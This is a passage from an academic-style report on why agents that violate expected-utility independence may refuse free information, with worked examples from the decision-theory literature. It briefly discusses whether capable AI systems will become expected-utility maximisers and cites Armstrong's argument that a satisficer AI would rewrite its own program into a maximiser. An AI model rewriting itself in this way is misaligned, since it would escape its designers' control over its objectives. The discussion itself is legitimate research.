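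Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, objects that this treats the agent's first choice as a plan for exactly two situations, hearing "black" and hearing "not black". The agent may also think that it might hear nothing. He argues that the relevant situations are the ones the agent itself considers possible. If it would prefer one bet in all of them, it should prefer that bet now. But an agent that would prefer the bet on red or black after hearing "not black", and the bet on green or black after hearing nothing, may prefer either bet now without being inconsistent. Hill constructs such an agent, which thinks it has a 2/3 chance of hearing nothing.

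This reply doesn't work directly once someone has offered the news, because an agent that accepts knows that it will hear either "black" or "not black". Hill proves that if such an agent is consistent in his sense, any probability it allows for black must be compatible with any split it allows between red and green among the remaining balls. The agent's original beliefs don't meet this condition, because red makes up 1/3 of the remaining balls if none are black and all of them if 60 are black. Hill concludes that the agent's beliefs change when it accepts the offer, before it hears anything.

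Hill compares accepting the news to buying property insurance. The buyer should use the probability of damage given that she is insured, since having insurance may affect it. Likewise, the agent should value accepting the news using the beliefs it would have after accepting. Hill shows that the information then has non-negative value in every choice if and only if every probability distribution the agent considers possible after accepting is one it would also have considered possible after declining. He infers that an agent refuses free information only when accepting would make it lose other information it expected to receive.

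In its plain sense, this proviso is hard to dispute. In the 2013 version of the paper, Hill imagines a manager called James who has a spy on a competitor's board and expects to learn the competitor's strategy in one market. Someone offers to tell him the competitor's strategy in another market, but accepting would expose the spy. James may reasonably decline, as might an expected-utility maximiser.

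It is less convincing in one of the cases Hill works out for the investor. In terms of the urn, she expects to learn whether the ball is red, and someone offers to tell her instead whether it is black. Hill supposes that if she accepts, she will come to think the chance of black is between 1/5 and 3/5 and the chance of red is between 2/15 and 4/5. Suppose she can bet on red or on green. If she declines the offer, she bets on red, with a value of 1/3. If she accepts, she bets on red when the ball isn't black, with a lowest value of 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, so she would refuse the offer.

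The loss behind this refusal comes from her new uncertainty about red, although nobody has given her a reason to doubt the evidence that put its chance at 1/3. The information she gives up doesn't explain the refusal, because learning whether the ball is red would be worth nothing in this choice. She can already bet on red, and when the ball isn't red the lowest chance of green is zero. In Hill's calculation, an agent that declines also chooses immediately, before the information it expected would have arrived.

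This is hard to see under Hill's definition of informativeness. One source is at least as informative as another if the agent would do at least as well with it in every choice, whatever its utilities, judged by the agent's own beliefs. Any agent that refuses an offer would then count as losing information if it accepted. The proviso therefore can't fail, and it explains a refusal only if one can say separately what the agent would have learned, as one can with James's spy.

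Suppose the agent at the urn expects no other news. It has counted 30 red balls, so every distribution it considers possible gives red a chance of exactly 1/3. For the news about black never to have negative value, its beliefs after accepting must still give red that chance and also have the form Hill requires. Only beliefs with a single distribution do both, because if the agent allowed two different chances of black, red's share of the balls that aren't black would differ too. The agent would have to settle on an exact number of black balls as soon as it agreed to hear the news. Hill points out that it could do this, so refusal isn't inevitable, but he gives it no reason to. In the 2013 version, he left how beliefs should change after such an offer to future research.

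The difficulty is clearer in the card example, where the agent knows all the odds. The gamble is better than the sure 100 after a blue card, and the two plans pay the same after a red one. By Hill's condition, an agent that has agreed to hear the colour must therefore prefer the gamble plan to the safe plan. It could do so by valuing the gamble plan in stages, at 100.09 instead of 98.31. But it would then have to value the same odds differently depending on whether it was about to learn the colour, which conflicts with Wakker's assumption that only the final odds matter.

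## Which kinds of information are refused

The agent in the card example would give up as much as 1.69 points to avoid hearing the colour of the card, yet it would also give up points to hear the number. It objects to news that leaves it facing a gamble. It isn't averse to information as such, because the number also reveals the colour (only cards 1 to 11 are blue).

### Perfect information

Suppose someone tells the agent the number before it chooses a plan. On cards 1 to 10 it takes the gamble and gets 130. On card 11 it takes the sure 100, and on a red card it gets 100 whatever it does. This gives it a 10% chance of 130 and otherwise 100, which is worth 100 + 30 × 0.10² = 100.3. Without the information, its best plan is worth 100, so it would give up as much as 0.3 points to learn the number.

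Schlee (1991), in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, proved that an agent never refuses perfect information if it satisfies a weak dominance axiom. He writes a lottery as (z; p), where z lists the prizes z₁, …, zₙ and p lists their probabilities. V(z; p) is the value of the lottery to the agent, and u(zᵢ) is the value of getting the prize zᵢ for certain. The axiom is:

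If u(z′ᵢ) ≥ u(zᵢ) for i = 1, …, n, then V(z′; p) ≥ V(z; p) for all p.

In other words, replacing prizes with others that are at least as good, while keeping the probabilities the same, never makes a lottery worse.

Schlee also assumes that V is continuous, that it depends only on the final odds, and that the agent values a prize the same whichever lottery it came from. The last assumption is a form of consequentialism, so his agent, unlike Machina's, ignores past risks.

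The proof is short. Let the unknown state be one of n possibilities, and let a* be the agent's best act without information.

1. With perfect information, the agent picks the act with the best prize in each state. In every state, that prize is at least as good as the one a* would give.
2. The probabilities of the states are the same in both cases. By the axiom, the lottery the agent gets with perfect information is worth at least as much as the lottery it gets from a*.

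Conversely, an agent that violates the axiom will sometimes refuse perfect information. For such an agent, some list of prizes z′ is at least as good as another list z in every state, yet the agent values z′ less. Given a choice between the two, it takes z if it has no information. With perfect information it would take the better prize in each state and end up with z′, so it refuses the information.

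The rule that squares the chance of each prize separately has this defect. An agent with that rule, offered a sure 100 or a coin toss that pays 100 on heads and 101 on tails, takes the sure 100. If it were going to learn how the coin landed before choosing, it would take the 101 on tails, so it would value its prospect beforehand at only 50.25. It would therefore give up as much as 49.75 points to avoid learning the result, even though learning it might raise the prize by one point and could not lower it.

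Weak dominance is the independence axiom restricted to swaps between sure prizes. It is enough to ensure that an agent won't refuse free perfect information, because every signal then leaves the agent with a sure prize. But the agent in the card example still holds a lottery after learning that the card is blue, and weak dominance doesn't cover swapping one lottery for a better one, which requires the full independence axiom.

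Schlee thought his result about perfect information weakened the objection to theories without independence, though only "to some degree". That seems right, because perfect information is rare. It must reveal everything that affects the prizes, including the outcome of the gamble itself, and a weather forecast or a medical test doesn't. The proof also depends on the agent taking the best prize in every state, which a threshold satisficer might not do.

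### Blackwell's ordering

Comparing other kinds of news requires a definition of "more information", and the statistician David Blackwell gave the standard one in 1951. An information source is defined by the probability of each signal in each state of the world. One source is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by scrambling the first source's signals at random, in a way that doesn't depend on the state. If the matrices p and q contain the two sources' signal probabilities, with a row for each state, the first source is more informative when q = pr for some matrix r of scrambling probabilities.

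According to Blackwell's theorem, one source is more informative than another if and only if every expected-utility maximiser values the first at least as highly as the second (Li and Zhou, 2016, *Blackwell's informativeness ranking with uncertainty-averse preferences*). Good's theorem covers the special case in which the second source gives no information.

Li and Zhou illustrate the definition with a manager who wants to know whether 10% or 20% of the public like a new product. She can ask one person or two. If 10% like it, two people both say yes 1% of the time, and exactly one says yes 18% of the time. If 20% like it, the figures are 4% and 32%. Suppose an assistant hears both answers and reports "yes" after two yeses, "no" after two noes, and the result of a coin flip after a split. The manager then hears "yes" 1% + 9% = 10% of the time if 10% like the product and 4% + 16% = 20% of the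 time if 20% do, just as if she had asked one person. Asking two people is therefore more informative than asking one.

The manager can't do worse with two answers than with one, because she can ask both people, flip the coin herself and follow whatever policy she would have followed after asking one. This copying argument works for any agent that can commit to a policy and cares only about the final odds. It may fail for an agent that can't commit, because the agent may not stick to the copied policy once the signal arrives.

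Hilton's *Failure of Blackwell's Theorem under Machina's generalization of expected-utility analysis* (1990) studies agents that keep much of the standard analysis but drop independence. According to Li and Zhou's summary, the theorem can fail for these agents if they choose only after seeing the signal.

### Which additions some agent will reject

Safra and Sulganik (1995), in *On the Nonexistence of Blackwell's Theorem-Type Results with General Preference Relations*, examined how far Blackwell's theorem fails and described conditions under which information is still valuable. They also showed that for many types of added information, some decision maker will reject it.

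The card agent is this kind of decision maker. The table shows what different pieces of news are worth to it when it can't commit.

| News before the choice | Blue cards on which it gambles | Worth beforehand | Value of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 0 |
| Whether the card is number 1 | 1 | 100.003 | +0.003 |
| Whether the card is number 1, and its colour | 1 to 11 | 98.31 | −1.69 |
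| The number | 1 to 10 | 100.3 | +0.3 |
| Whether the card is number 11 | 1 to 10 | 100.3 | +0.3 |

The information increases down the first four rows, but the value rises, falls and rises again. If the agent knows only that the card isn't number 1, it takes the safe plan. If it also learns that the card is blue, it gambles, because it would win on nine of the ten remaining blue cards and values that gamble at 130 × 0.9² = 105.3. An agent that already expected to learn whether the card is number 1 would give up about 1.69 points to avoid also learning its colour.

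The last row shows that the agent can also welcome partial information. If the card isn't number 11, the news leaves 99 cards possible but rules out the only one on which the gamble does worse than the sure prize. Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank this news against news of the card's colour, because neither can be produced by adding noise to the other.

For news that reports whether some event has happened, we can work out exactly which additions are at risk. Let the event have probability e, and let the gamble win with probability q if the event happens. Every other outcome is 100 points, as in the card example. If the winning prize is just above 100/q², the agent will gamble once it knows the event has happened. Beforehand, the gamble plan is worth about

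100 × (1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − q)),

which is less than 100 whenever e and q are strictly between 0 and 1. With e = 0.11 and q = 10/11, the formula gives 98.22, the value of the gamble plan when the prize is 121.

The card agent will therefore refuse such news in at least one choice whenever the news would leave it unsure of the state if the event happened. The same construction works if the agent already expects some news and the additional news splits one possible message into finer ones. It fails only if each finer message reveals the state. In that case the agent gets the best prize in each of those states, and its prizes after the other messages don't change, so weak dominance guarantees that the additional news does no harm. Such an agent should therefore accept an investigation that fully answers whatever part of the question it addresses, but may refuse one that leaves that part partly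 unanswered.

The calculation doesn't cover noisy signals, such as a forecast that is right three times in four, because the prizes in Wakker's construction depend on the event that the news reports.

### Agents that don't know the odds

Li and Zhou showed that Blackwell's ordering still holds for a large class of agents that violate expected utility, provided they can commit to a plan. These agents dislike unknown odds, so they evaluate an option under many possible probability distributions and take the lowest value, sometimes giving less weight to distributions they find less plausible. The agent in Iskandar's coin example is a simple case.

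The card agent also fits the description mathematically, although it knows the odds. Under its squared-chance rule, a gamble's value equals the lowest average prize over all distributions that give each set of cards at least the square of its true probability. For a coin toss for 100 points, these distributions put the chance of winning between 1/4 and 3/4, so the lowest average is 25 points.

For an agent of this class, with a technical condition on its beliefs, one source is worth at least as much as another in every choice if and only if it is more informative in Blackwell's sense. The agent must know how likely each signal is in each state, even if it doesn't know how likely the states are. The manager may have no idea whether 10% or 20% of people like the product, but she knows how likely each sample result is in either case.

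An optimist that values every option by its best possible outcome is outside the class. Li and Zhou point out that if it considers every distribution possible, all sources are worth the same to it, however informative. More information still doesn't hurt it, but we can't learn from its choices which source is better.

Without commitment, the result holds only for agents whose beliefs have a structure that the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider called rectangularity. The set of distributions the agent considers possible must include every combination of possible chances of the signals with possible beliefs after each signal. Beliefs about the urn with 30 red balls among 90 don't have this structure. The agent thinks there may be no black balls, and that all the balls that aren't black may be red. Combining the two would make all 90 balls red, which the agent knows is false.

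In *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity* (2020), Jian Li asks whether such an agent might dislike partial news even when it has no choice to make. The paper uses the same urn, but with yellow balls where this report has black ones. Suppose someone holds a bet that pays 1 if the ball is green or black, and can't change it. If she learns nothing until the ball is revealed, the bet is worth 2/3, as before.

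Now suppose she will first hear whether the ball is black, and she values the bet by working backwards from what she will think then. If the ball is black, the bet is worth 1. If it isn't, the bet's lowest value is 0, because there may be no green balls. There may also be no black balls, so when she combines the two cases, the lowest value of the whole bet is 0. The whole bet has known odds, but because of the news she values it as two bets with unknown odds.

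Li shows that this aversion is equivalent to a property called event complementarity. Suppose that after learning that an event E happened, the agent would be indifferent between its bet and a sure prize x. Event complementarity requires that, before learning this, the agent likes the bet at least as much as an altered version that pays x whenever E happens. In the urn, E is "not black" and x is 0. The original bet is worth 2/3 and the altered bet is worth 0.

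An agent is always averse to partial news if it values a bet at its lowest expected value over a set of distributions and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. Among other agents that dislike unknown odds, one well-known family is indifferent to partial news, and two others are certain to be averse to it only for bets whose odds they know.

Li's agent refuses because it cares how the uncertainty resolves. Wakker's agent cares only about the final odds, so it wouldn't mind hearing the colour if it were stuck with one plan. Valuing a bet in stages doesn't always make news unwelcome, though. The version of the card agent that values bets this way puts a higher value on the gamble plan if it will hear the colour, so it violates event complementarity and would like to be told.

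There is still a parallel with Schlee's result. In an earlier version of the work, *Preferences for Information and Ambiguity*, Li (2013) let the agent choose after receiving the information, and found that aversion to partial information with a fixed bet is equivalent to a preference for perfect information when there is a choice to make.

All of these results assume that the agent understands the source. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, drop this assumption. For example, their agent may know that one of two messages will arrive but not how often each does. The agent works out what its best choice would be worth after each message, transforms the two values to reflect its attitude to not knowing, and then averages them.

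Suppose two agents differ only in how they treat a source they don't fully understand, and their best choices are worth 80 after one message from it and 20 after the other. The neutral agent averages these and values the source at 50. The cautious agent might average the square roots and square the result, which gives 45. If the best choice without the source is worth 48, the cautious agent refuses the source and the neutral one accepts it.

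Eichberger and Pasichnichenko propose a new ordering of information sources for such cases and prove a theorem like Blackwell's for it. Their theorem reduces to Blackwell's when the agent knows exactly how signals and states are related. A source that is more informative in the new sense is better than a less informative one, but it may still be worse than no source, since the value of information can be negative.

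### Agents that update incorrectly

An agent can satisfy the independence axiom and still do worse with more information if it updates its beliefs in the wrong way. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks which updating rules guarantee that more information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off. Unlike Wakker, he judges the results by the correct probabilities, so his agent might willingly consult a source of information that makes it worse off.

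In one example, two states are equally likely. The agent can do nothing and get 0, or act and get 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one. It should act only if the good state has a probability of at least 3/5.

Suppose a signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 9/16. The agent should do nothing in both cases. If it overreacts to the favorable signal and raises the probability to 5/8 instead, it acts and loses 1.875 on average. The favorable signal arrives in 8 cases out of 9, so having the source lowers the agent's expected payoff by about 1.67.

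Earlier work by others had shown that an agent that underreacts to signals always does at least as well with some information as with none. It may ignore a signal that ought to change its mind, but then it does what it would have done with no signal. It can still do worse with more information. Suppose the agent moves its belief only half as far as it should. If a signal moves the correct probability of the good state from 1/2 to either 0 or 3/4, the agent moves to 5/8 in the second case and acts, for an average gain of 5. A more informative source moves the correct probability to 0, 5/8 or 7/8, each a third of the time. After the middle signal the agent moves only to 9/16 and does nothing, although it should act, and its average gain falls to 4.58.

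Whitmeyer's main theorem concerns updating rules that distort the correct belief in the same way whatever the source of information. Among these, Bayes' law is the only one under which more information never hurts and strictly more information helps in some choice. If there are more than two states and the distortion is continuous, the only other rule under which more information never hurts is to hold one fixed belief whatever the signal, in which case information doesn't help either.

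## Whether refusing free information is irrational

Wakker's result is that an agent that never declines free information satisfies the independence axiom. It becomes an argument for the axiom if we add the premise that a rational agent never declines free information, since it then follows that a rational agent satisfies independence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks a rational agent can violate independence has to reject one of its premises. The claim that accepting all free information requires independence fails for resolute agents and Machina's agents, because they can violate the axiom without having any reason to refuse. It holds for sophisticated agents that look only at what can still happen, so for them the question is whether refusing is irrational.

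Many people think refusing free information is obviously irrational. Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how paying to avoid free evidence could be worthwhile, because a sensible person who thought the evidence unhelpful would ignore it. But the agent in the card example knows that it wouldn't ignore the colour. Someone who thinks the refusal is irrational has to explain what is wrong with being an agent of this kind.

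### Gustafsson's argument for independence

Kelsey wanted someone to derive Wakker's principle about information from more basic assumptions. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) instead argues for independence without using that principle, from assumptions about how an agent should follow its preferences over time.

Suppose someone will turn over the card, and if it is blue, the agent will choose between the sure 100 and the gamble. Gustafsson assumes that rationality requires the following at every point the agent reaches or could reach: the agent doesn't follow a plan if it could follow another whose prospects from that point it prefers. Before the draw, this rules out planning to gamble, because the agent values that plan at 98.31 and the safe plan at 100. After a blue card, it rules out taking the sure 100, because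 the agent values the gamble at 107.4. The agent has to do one or the other on a blue card, so it violates the requirement either way. Gustafsson also assumes that rational preferences never force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, and concludes that the agent's preferences are irrational.

He then adds a choice before the draw to show how the agent loses money. In the card example, the agent can pay 1 point to lock in the sure 100, or it can wait. A sophisticated agent foresees that if it waits it will gamble on a blue card, so it pays. In the series of trades described earlier, only the naive agent lost money.

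An agent suffers a sure loss if, whatever happens, it ends up with less than it could have had by acting differently. The table shows what the agent gets if it pays and what it would get if it heard the colour, so we can check whether it suffers a sure loss here.

| | Cards 1–10 | Card 11 | Cards 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 point not to hear | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Hears and gambles on blue | 130 | 0 | 100 |
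| Hears and takes the sure 100 on blue | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Compared with hearing the colour and taking the sure 100, paying leaves the agent 1 point worse off on every card. But the agent knows that it would have gambled after hearing the colour. Compared with gambling, paying leaves it 31 points worse off on cards 1 to 10, 1 point worse off on a red card and 99 points better off on card 11. Paying is therefore not a sure loss, because it protects the agent against card 11. If the agent can decline the news without paying, it gets 100 on every card and there is no sure loss by either comparison.

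So the charge of irrationality depends on whether the agent could have heard the colour and still taken the sure 100. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent can follow it intentionally, and only the agent's own preference for the gamble would stop it from taking the sure 100. Bradley and Steele count only what the agent can do now, and treat its later choices as facts to predict. They give the example of Odysseus, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay on board. He knows he would jump, so he has himself tied to the mast.

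It seems sensible for Odysseus to have himself tied up, because he expects the song to drive him mad. The card agent's payment resembles his ropes, but the agent expects to be in its right mind and following the same rule as before. It is paying to protect itself from its own sound judgement. This counts against the rule, even if an agent that follows the rule does well to pay.

Gustafsson's argument also rests on the assumption that after a blue card the agent should choose by its preference between the remaining options. The argument therefore doesn't apply to resolute agents or Machina's agents.

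The argument covers agents whose preference reverses, like the card agent's. It doesn't cover the pattern of choices named after the economist Maurice Allais, because someone with that pattern might be indifferent between the two options once the card is blue. Such a person takes the safe plan when red cards pay 100 and the gamble plan when they pay nothing. Gustafsson has a separate argument for that pattern. In terms of the cards, suppose a coin toss decides whether red cards pay 100 or nothing. After the toss, the agent can have the plan it prefers for 0.05 points or the other plan for free. If red cards pay 100, it buys the safe plan, because 99.95 is more than 98.31. If they pay nothing, it buys the gamble plan, because 1.25 is more than 1.21.

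Before the toss, the agent therefore faces a 5% chance of 130, a 50% chance of 100 and a 45% chance of nothing, and it gives up 0.05 points in every case. If it took the free plan whichever way the coin landed, it would have the same chances and give up nothing. An agent that cares only about the final odds must regard giving up the points as a waste. But the agent wastes them only because, after the toss, it disregards how the coin might have landed, so resolute agents and Machina's agents can avoid the waste here too.

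Violations that involve indifference are harder to rule out. To derive the full independence axiom that expected-utility theory needs, Gustafsson also assumes that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries, that its preferences are transitive, and that improving any prize in a lottery always improves the lottery. He describes these assumptions as notably stronger.

### Buchak's defence of risk avoidance

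The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended agents whose extra weight on bad outcomes leads them to violate independence. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) sets out her theory, which generalises the squared-chance rule by letting each agent transform the chances with its own risk profile r, an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The theory reduces to expected utility if r(x) = x, and to the card agent's rule if r(x) = x² and points are utilities.

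On Buchak's view, the risk profile describes how the agent pursues its goals, not what they are. Two people can value money the same way while one cares more about how badly things might turn out. If that is a reasonable way to differ, the card agent's preferences are reasonable, and its refusal follows from them.

Buchak offered an explanation of such refusals in 2010. Evidence that could change an agent's choice nearly always carries some risk of changing it for the worse. If the card is number 11, the agent loses 100 points by learning that it is blue, and if it is one of cards 1 to 10, the agent gains 30. By Good's theorem, the chance that evidence will help an expected-utility maximiser always makes up for the chance that it will mislead, but it may not for an agent that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

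This makes the refusal easier to understand, but it doesn't answer the worry about the agent's later judgement. After a blue card, the agent has the same attitude to risk and still gambles, even though the risk of drawing card 11 has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 11.

Buchak also suggested a compromise, on which an agent that declines evidence may be pursuing its goals well but failing as an inquirer, because inquirers ought to want accurate beliefs. One could then criticize the agent for refusing evidence without calling its choice a mistake.

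Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise fails. They consider an agent that cares only about the accuracy of its belief in some claim X. It gives X a probability of 0.65, and it can look at evidence that will move this to 0.7 or 0.6 with equal probability. A common measure of accuracy is minus the squared distance between the probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. By this measure, an agent that maximizes its average accuracy expects −0.2275 if it doesn't look and −0.225 if it does, so it looks.

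This measure doesn't suit an agent that squares its chances. Such an agent would expect a probability of 0.5 to score better than its own 0.65, so it would have a reason to change its belief without new evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore require a measure on which the agent expects its own probability to score best. For the squared-chance rule, one such measure divides the squared distance by the larger of the probabilities of X and not-X. This gives the following scores.

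| | X false, evidence for X | X false, evidence against X | X true, evidence against X | X true, evidence for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Looks | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| Doesn't look | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

Under the squared-chance rule, not looking is worth −0.455 and looking is worth −0.47, so the agent does better by not looking even though it cares only about accuracy. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that for every differentiable risk-avoidant profile, there are beliefs for which this happens on every accuracy measure that meets their conditions. It happens when the evidence would move the agent's probability only slightly. In practical choices, such weak evidence is usually harmless because it doesn't change what the agent does.

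One could avoid part of this conclusion by holding that an inquirer may act on any rational attitude to risk, including neutrality. Looking at the free information would then always be permissible, but still not always required. One could also object that the measure of accuracy lets an agent's attitude to risk partly determine what it should count as accurate. As a referee pointed out to Campbell-Moore and Salow, part of the appeal of Buchak's theory is that it keeps attitudes to risk separate from values.

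Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether to reject risk avoidance or to accept that avoiding evidence can be fine even for an inquirer, so they don't claim to have refuted Buchak. But their result makes her position harder to defend, because she can no longer agree with her critics that avoiding evidence is always some kind of failing.

### Refusing without violating independence

Expected-utility maximisers also refuse information when some condition of Good's theorem fails. One example is the reader mentioned earlier who doesn't want to hear how a novel ends. Bradley and Steele note that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed a similar case in 2008. Such cases don't count against Wakker's premise, because the information isn't free in his sense.

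Neth describes an agent that refuses information because it isn't certain that it will update correctly. This case is harder to dismiss, since the information is free and spoils nothing. The premise that rational agents never decline free information therefore has to be limited to agents that are certain to handle it rationally. Campbell-Moore and Salow include this condition in their definition of an ideal case.

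A defender of the card agent might ask for a similar exemption, since it also refuses because of what it expects to do later. But Neth's agent fears making a mistake, while the card agent expects to follow its rule correctly. Whether this counts against the card agent depends on whether one already thinks its rule is sound. If the rule is sound, the agent never makes a mistake and is just planning around a later choice it doesn't control. If the rule is not sound, the conflict between the agent's earlier and later choices is part of what is wrong with it.

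Agents that don't know the odds raise a further problem. Bradley and Steele give an example similar to the two coins described earlier. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and the agent can bet on a marble drawn from it, winning 3 if it is black and losing 1 if it is white. An agent that judges each option by its lowest possible expected value would give up almost 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

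They picture the agent as a committee. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White is sure that they are all in urn Y. If Mrs. Black could decide alone, she would want to know which urn was being used, because she would bet if it was X and decline if it was Y, for an average of 1.5. Mr. White would want to know too. But the committee values each option at the lowest value any member gives it, and both members can see that it won't bet if they learn the urn. They therefore agree to pay not to find out.

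From such cases, Bradley and Steele draw a three-way conflict:

- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- A rational agent may have beliefs too imprecise for a single probability distribution.
- Every plausible decision theory for imprecise beliefs sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

The worst-case rule itself violates independence, so Bradley and Steele also consider a more permissive rule, under which the committee may still pay not to learn. This rule gives up completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare every pair of options. The committee now rules out an option only if every member thinks another one is better. After learning the urn, the members disagree about the bet, so the committee may either bet or stay out. Mrs. Black can't predict which it will do, and she expects learning to be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on its choices. Paying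 0.1 not to learn is worth 0.9 to her, which falls between those extremes. She therefore can't say whether learning or paying is better, and the committee may pay.

However, this rule never requires the committee to pay. Each member alone is an expected-utility maximiser, so Good's theorem applies to her. The choices she would make after each signal are among those the committee might make. So at least one possible value of learning, as she sees it, is no lower than the value of not learning, and she can't say that not learning is definitely better.

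Bradley and Steele resolve the conflict by weakening their claim about irrationality. They propose that a rational agent may pay to avoid free evidence, as long as accepting it is also permissible. The weaker claim still supports Wakker's argument against agents like the card agent, whose preferences require it to refuse. But they weakened the claim because they found the case for imprecise beliefs compelling. Someone who finds Buchak's case for risk avoidance equally compelling could weaken it further and accept that a rational agent may be required to refuse.

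The rationality of refusing information also depends on whether the agent can ignore it once it has it. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, argue that an agent that represents its uncertainty with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even information relevant to what it is trying to predict. An agent that can do this has no reason to pay to avoid information, and the committee pays only because it will use what it learns.

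### Whether capable AI systems must maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI argue that very capable systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers, because an agent that doesn't can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss, and capable systems will avoid such losses. Bales (2023) examines this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and traces it to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

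Bales accepts that there are arguments of this kind for independence, but he finds none for continuity, another axiom of expected-utility theory. Continuity implies that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble that gives a high enough chance of A and otherwise gives C. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and pay the same to avoid a 1% or 0.001% risk. The agent gets a lower risk of C for its penny, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may seem foolish. Bales suggests that an AI system that gives infinite weight to some kinds of suffering might behave this way.

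Independence is therefore a more favourable case for the argument than continuity. Even so, the loss in Gustafsson's example is guaranteed only relative to a plan the agent wouldn't carry out. To profit from the card agent, someone would have to know its rule, control whether it hears the colour, and offer one of the gambles that make it refuse. With those cards, they could get less than 1.78 points from each choice. The agent could also avoid the loss by becoming resolute, while still violating independence.

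Bales gives more general reasons to doubt that capable systems will become impossible to exploit. Being exploitable in theory does an agent no harm unless someone can take advantage of it. Most real exploitation relies on things like fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. Exact expected-utility maximisation can also be computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, and developers could spend the effort of satisfying the axioms on making the system better at something else. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. These preferences are exploitable, yet companies keep using this procedure despite fierce competition.

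He finds a weaker claim more plausible, that the pressure to make AI systems competent will push them towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and where others are likely to exploit them. This pressure may not remove an aversion to information, even though users constantly offer these systems information. Most of those offers don't have the structure of the card example, and the card agent would accept many of them.

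Training could have a larger effect than exploitation. Suppose developers reward a system for its average score over many draws of the cards. The safe plan averages 100 points and the gamble plan averages 102, so the card agent scores 2 points less per draw on average, whether or not anyone offers it information. This training would therefore tend to remove the squared-chance rule, and with it the refusal of information. The argument gives a reason to expect expected-utility maximisation only where developers reward an average, but it would apply even if Buchak were right that risk-avoidant agents are rational.

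## Whether a threshold satisficer would pay not to know

The card agent refuses information because of how it weighs probabilities. A threshold satisficer averages prizes in the ordinary way, but it treats every option whose expected value reaches its threshold t as equally acceptable, which is enough to violate the independence axiom. It can also refuse free information, depending on its tie-breaking rule.

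### A game show

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as an agent that sometimes chooses differently. One reader asked why the satisficer would need to rewrite itself when it could just make the choices a maximiser would make. The commenter BruceyB answered with a case, which he admitted was contrived, where that doesn't work.

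Sally the Satisficer wants an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. She appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, she gets 8 paperclips. If it lands heads, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, he offers her 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because they meet her target, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which falls short. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get the 10, and would therefore expect 9 before the toss. Sally can reach her target by becoming a maximiser before the coin is tossed.

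Sally violates independence. She is indifferent between a sure 9 and a sure 10 because both are acceptable to her. If each is mixed evenly with a sure 8, the mixtures have expected values of 8.5 and 9. Only the second is acceptable, so she prefers it. She also violates the strict form of the axiom. She prefers a sure 9 to a sure 8, but if each is mixed evenly with a sure 12, the expected values are 10.5 and 10, and she is indifferent between the mixtures.

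Now suppose that Sally can't rewrite herself, but the host lets her choose a plan before she sees the coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first prize | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Wait for the second | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If she chooses without seeing the coin, she waits, because only waiting reaches 9. If she sees the coin first, she takes the 9 after heads, and her prospect before she sees it is worth 8.5. Seeing the coin therefore has a value of −0.5.

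The threshold satisficer is one of the cases with indifference that Wakker set aside. It never strictly prefers the option with the lower expected value, so its preferences can change between indifference and strict preference but can't reverse as the card agent's do.

In BruceyB's version, the expected value of waiting only just reaches the target of 9. Raising the second prize from 10 to 12 makes waiting worth (12 + 8)/2 = 10, which is 1 above the target, while taking the first prize is still worth 8.5. Sally still takes the 9 if she sees the coin, so she would pay not to see it. The fee doesn't change her threshold, so she can pay 1 paperclip and still have an expected value of 9. She would pay any fee below 1.5, because when no option reaches the threshold she takes the one with the highest expected value, and waiting would still be worth more than 8.5 after the fee.

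She is also indifferent among prices up to 1 paperclip. If one stagehand sells a blindfold for 0.1 paperclips and another sells the same one for 0.9, either purchase leaves her with at least 9. If she takes the first acceptable offer, she buys from whichever stagehand offers first.

One commenter objected that Sally would look at the original show, see that it was worth 9, and be content until she lost the toss. That is true of a naive satisficer, which counts the 10 as available because nothing prevents it from waiting. It has no reason to avoid seeing the coin, and it ends up with 8.5. Only a sophisticated satisficer, which knows how it breaks ties, would refuse to look at the coin.

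Refusing to look is also only one of several remedies. With a second prize of 12, Sally could decline to look, rewrite herself as a maximiser, or get the host to lock in the 12. Each is worth 10 to her, so all are acceptable and she chooses among them by her tie-breaking rule. Unless refusing is the only remedy available, we can't predict that she will pay not to know.

### When the refusal disappears

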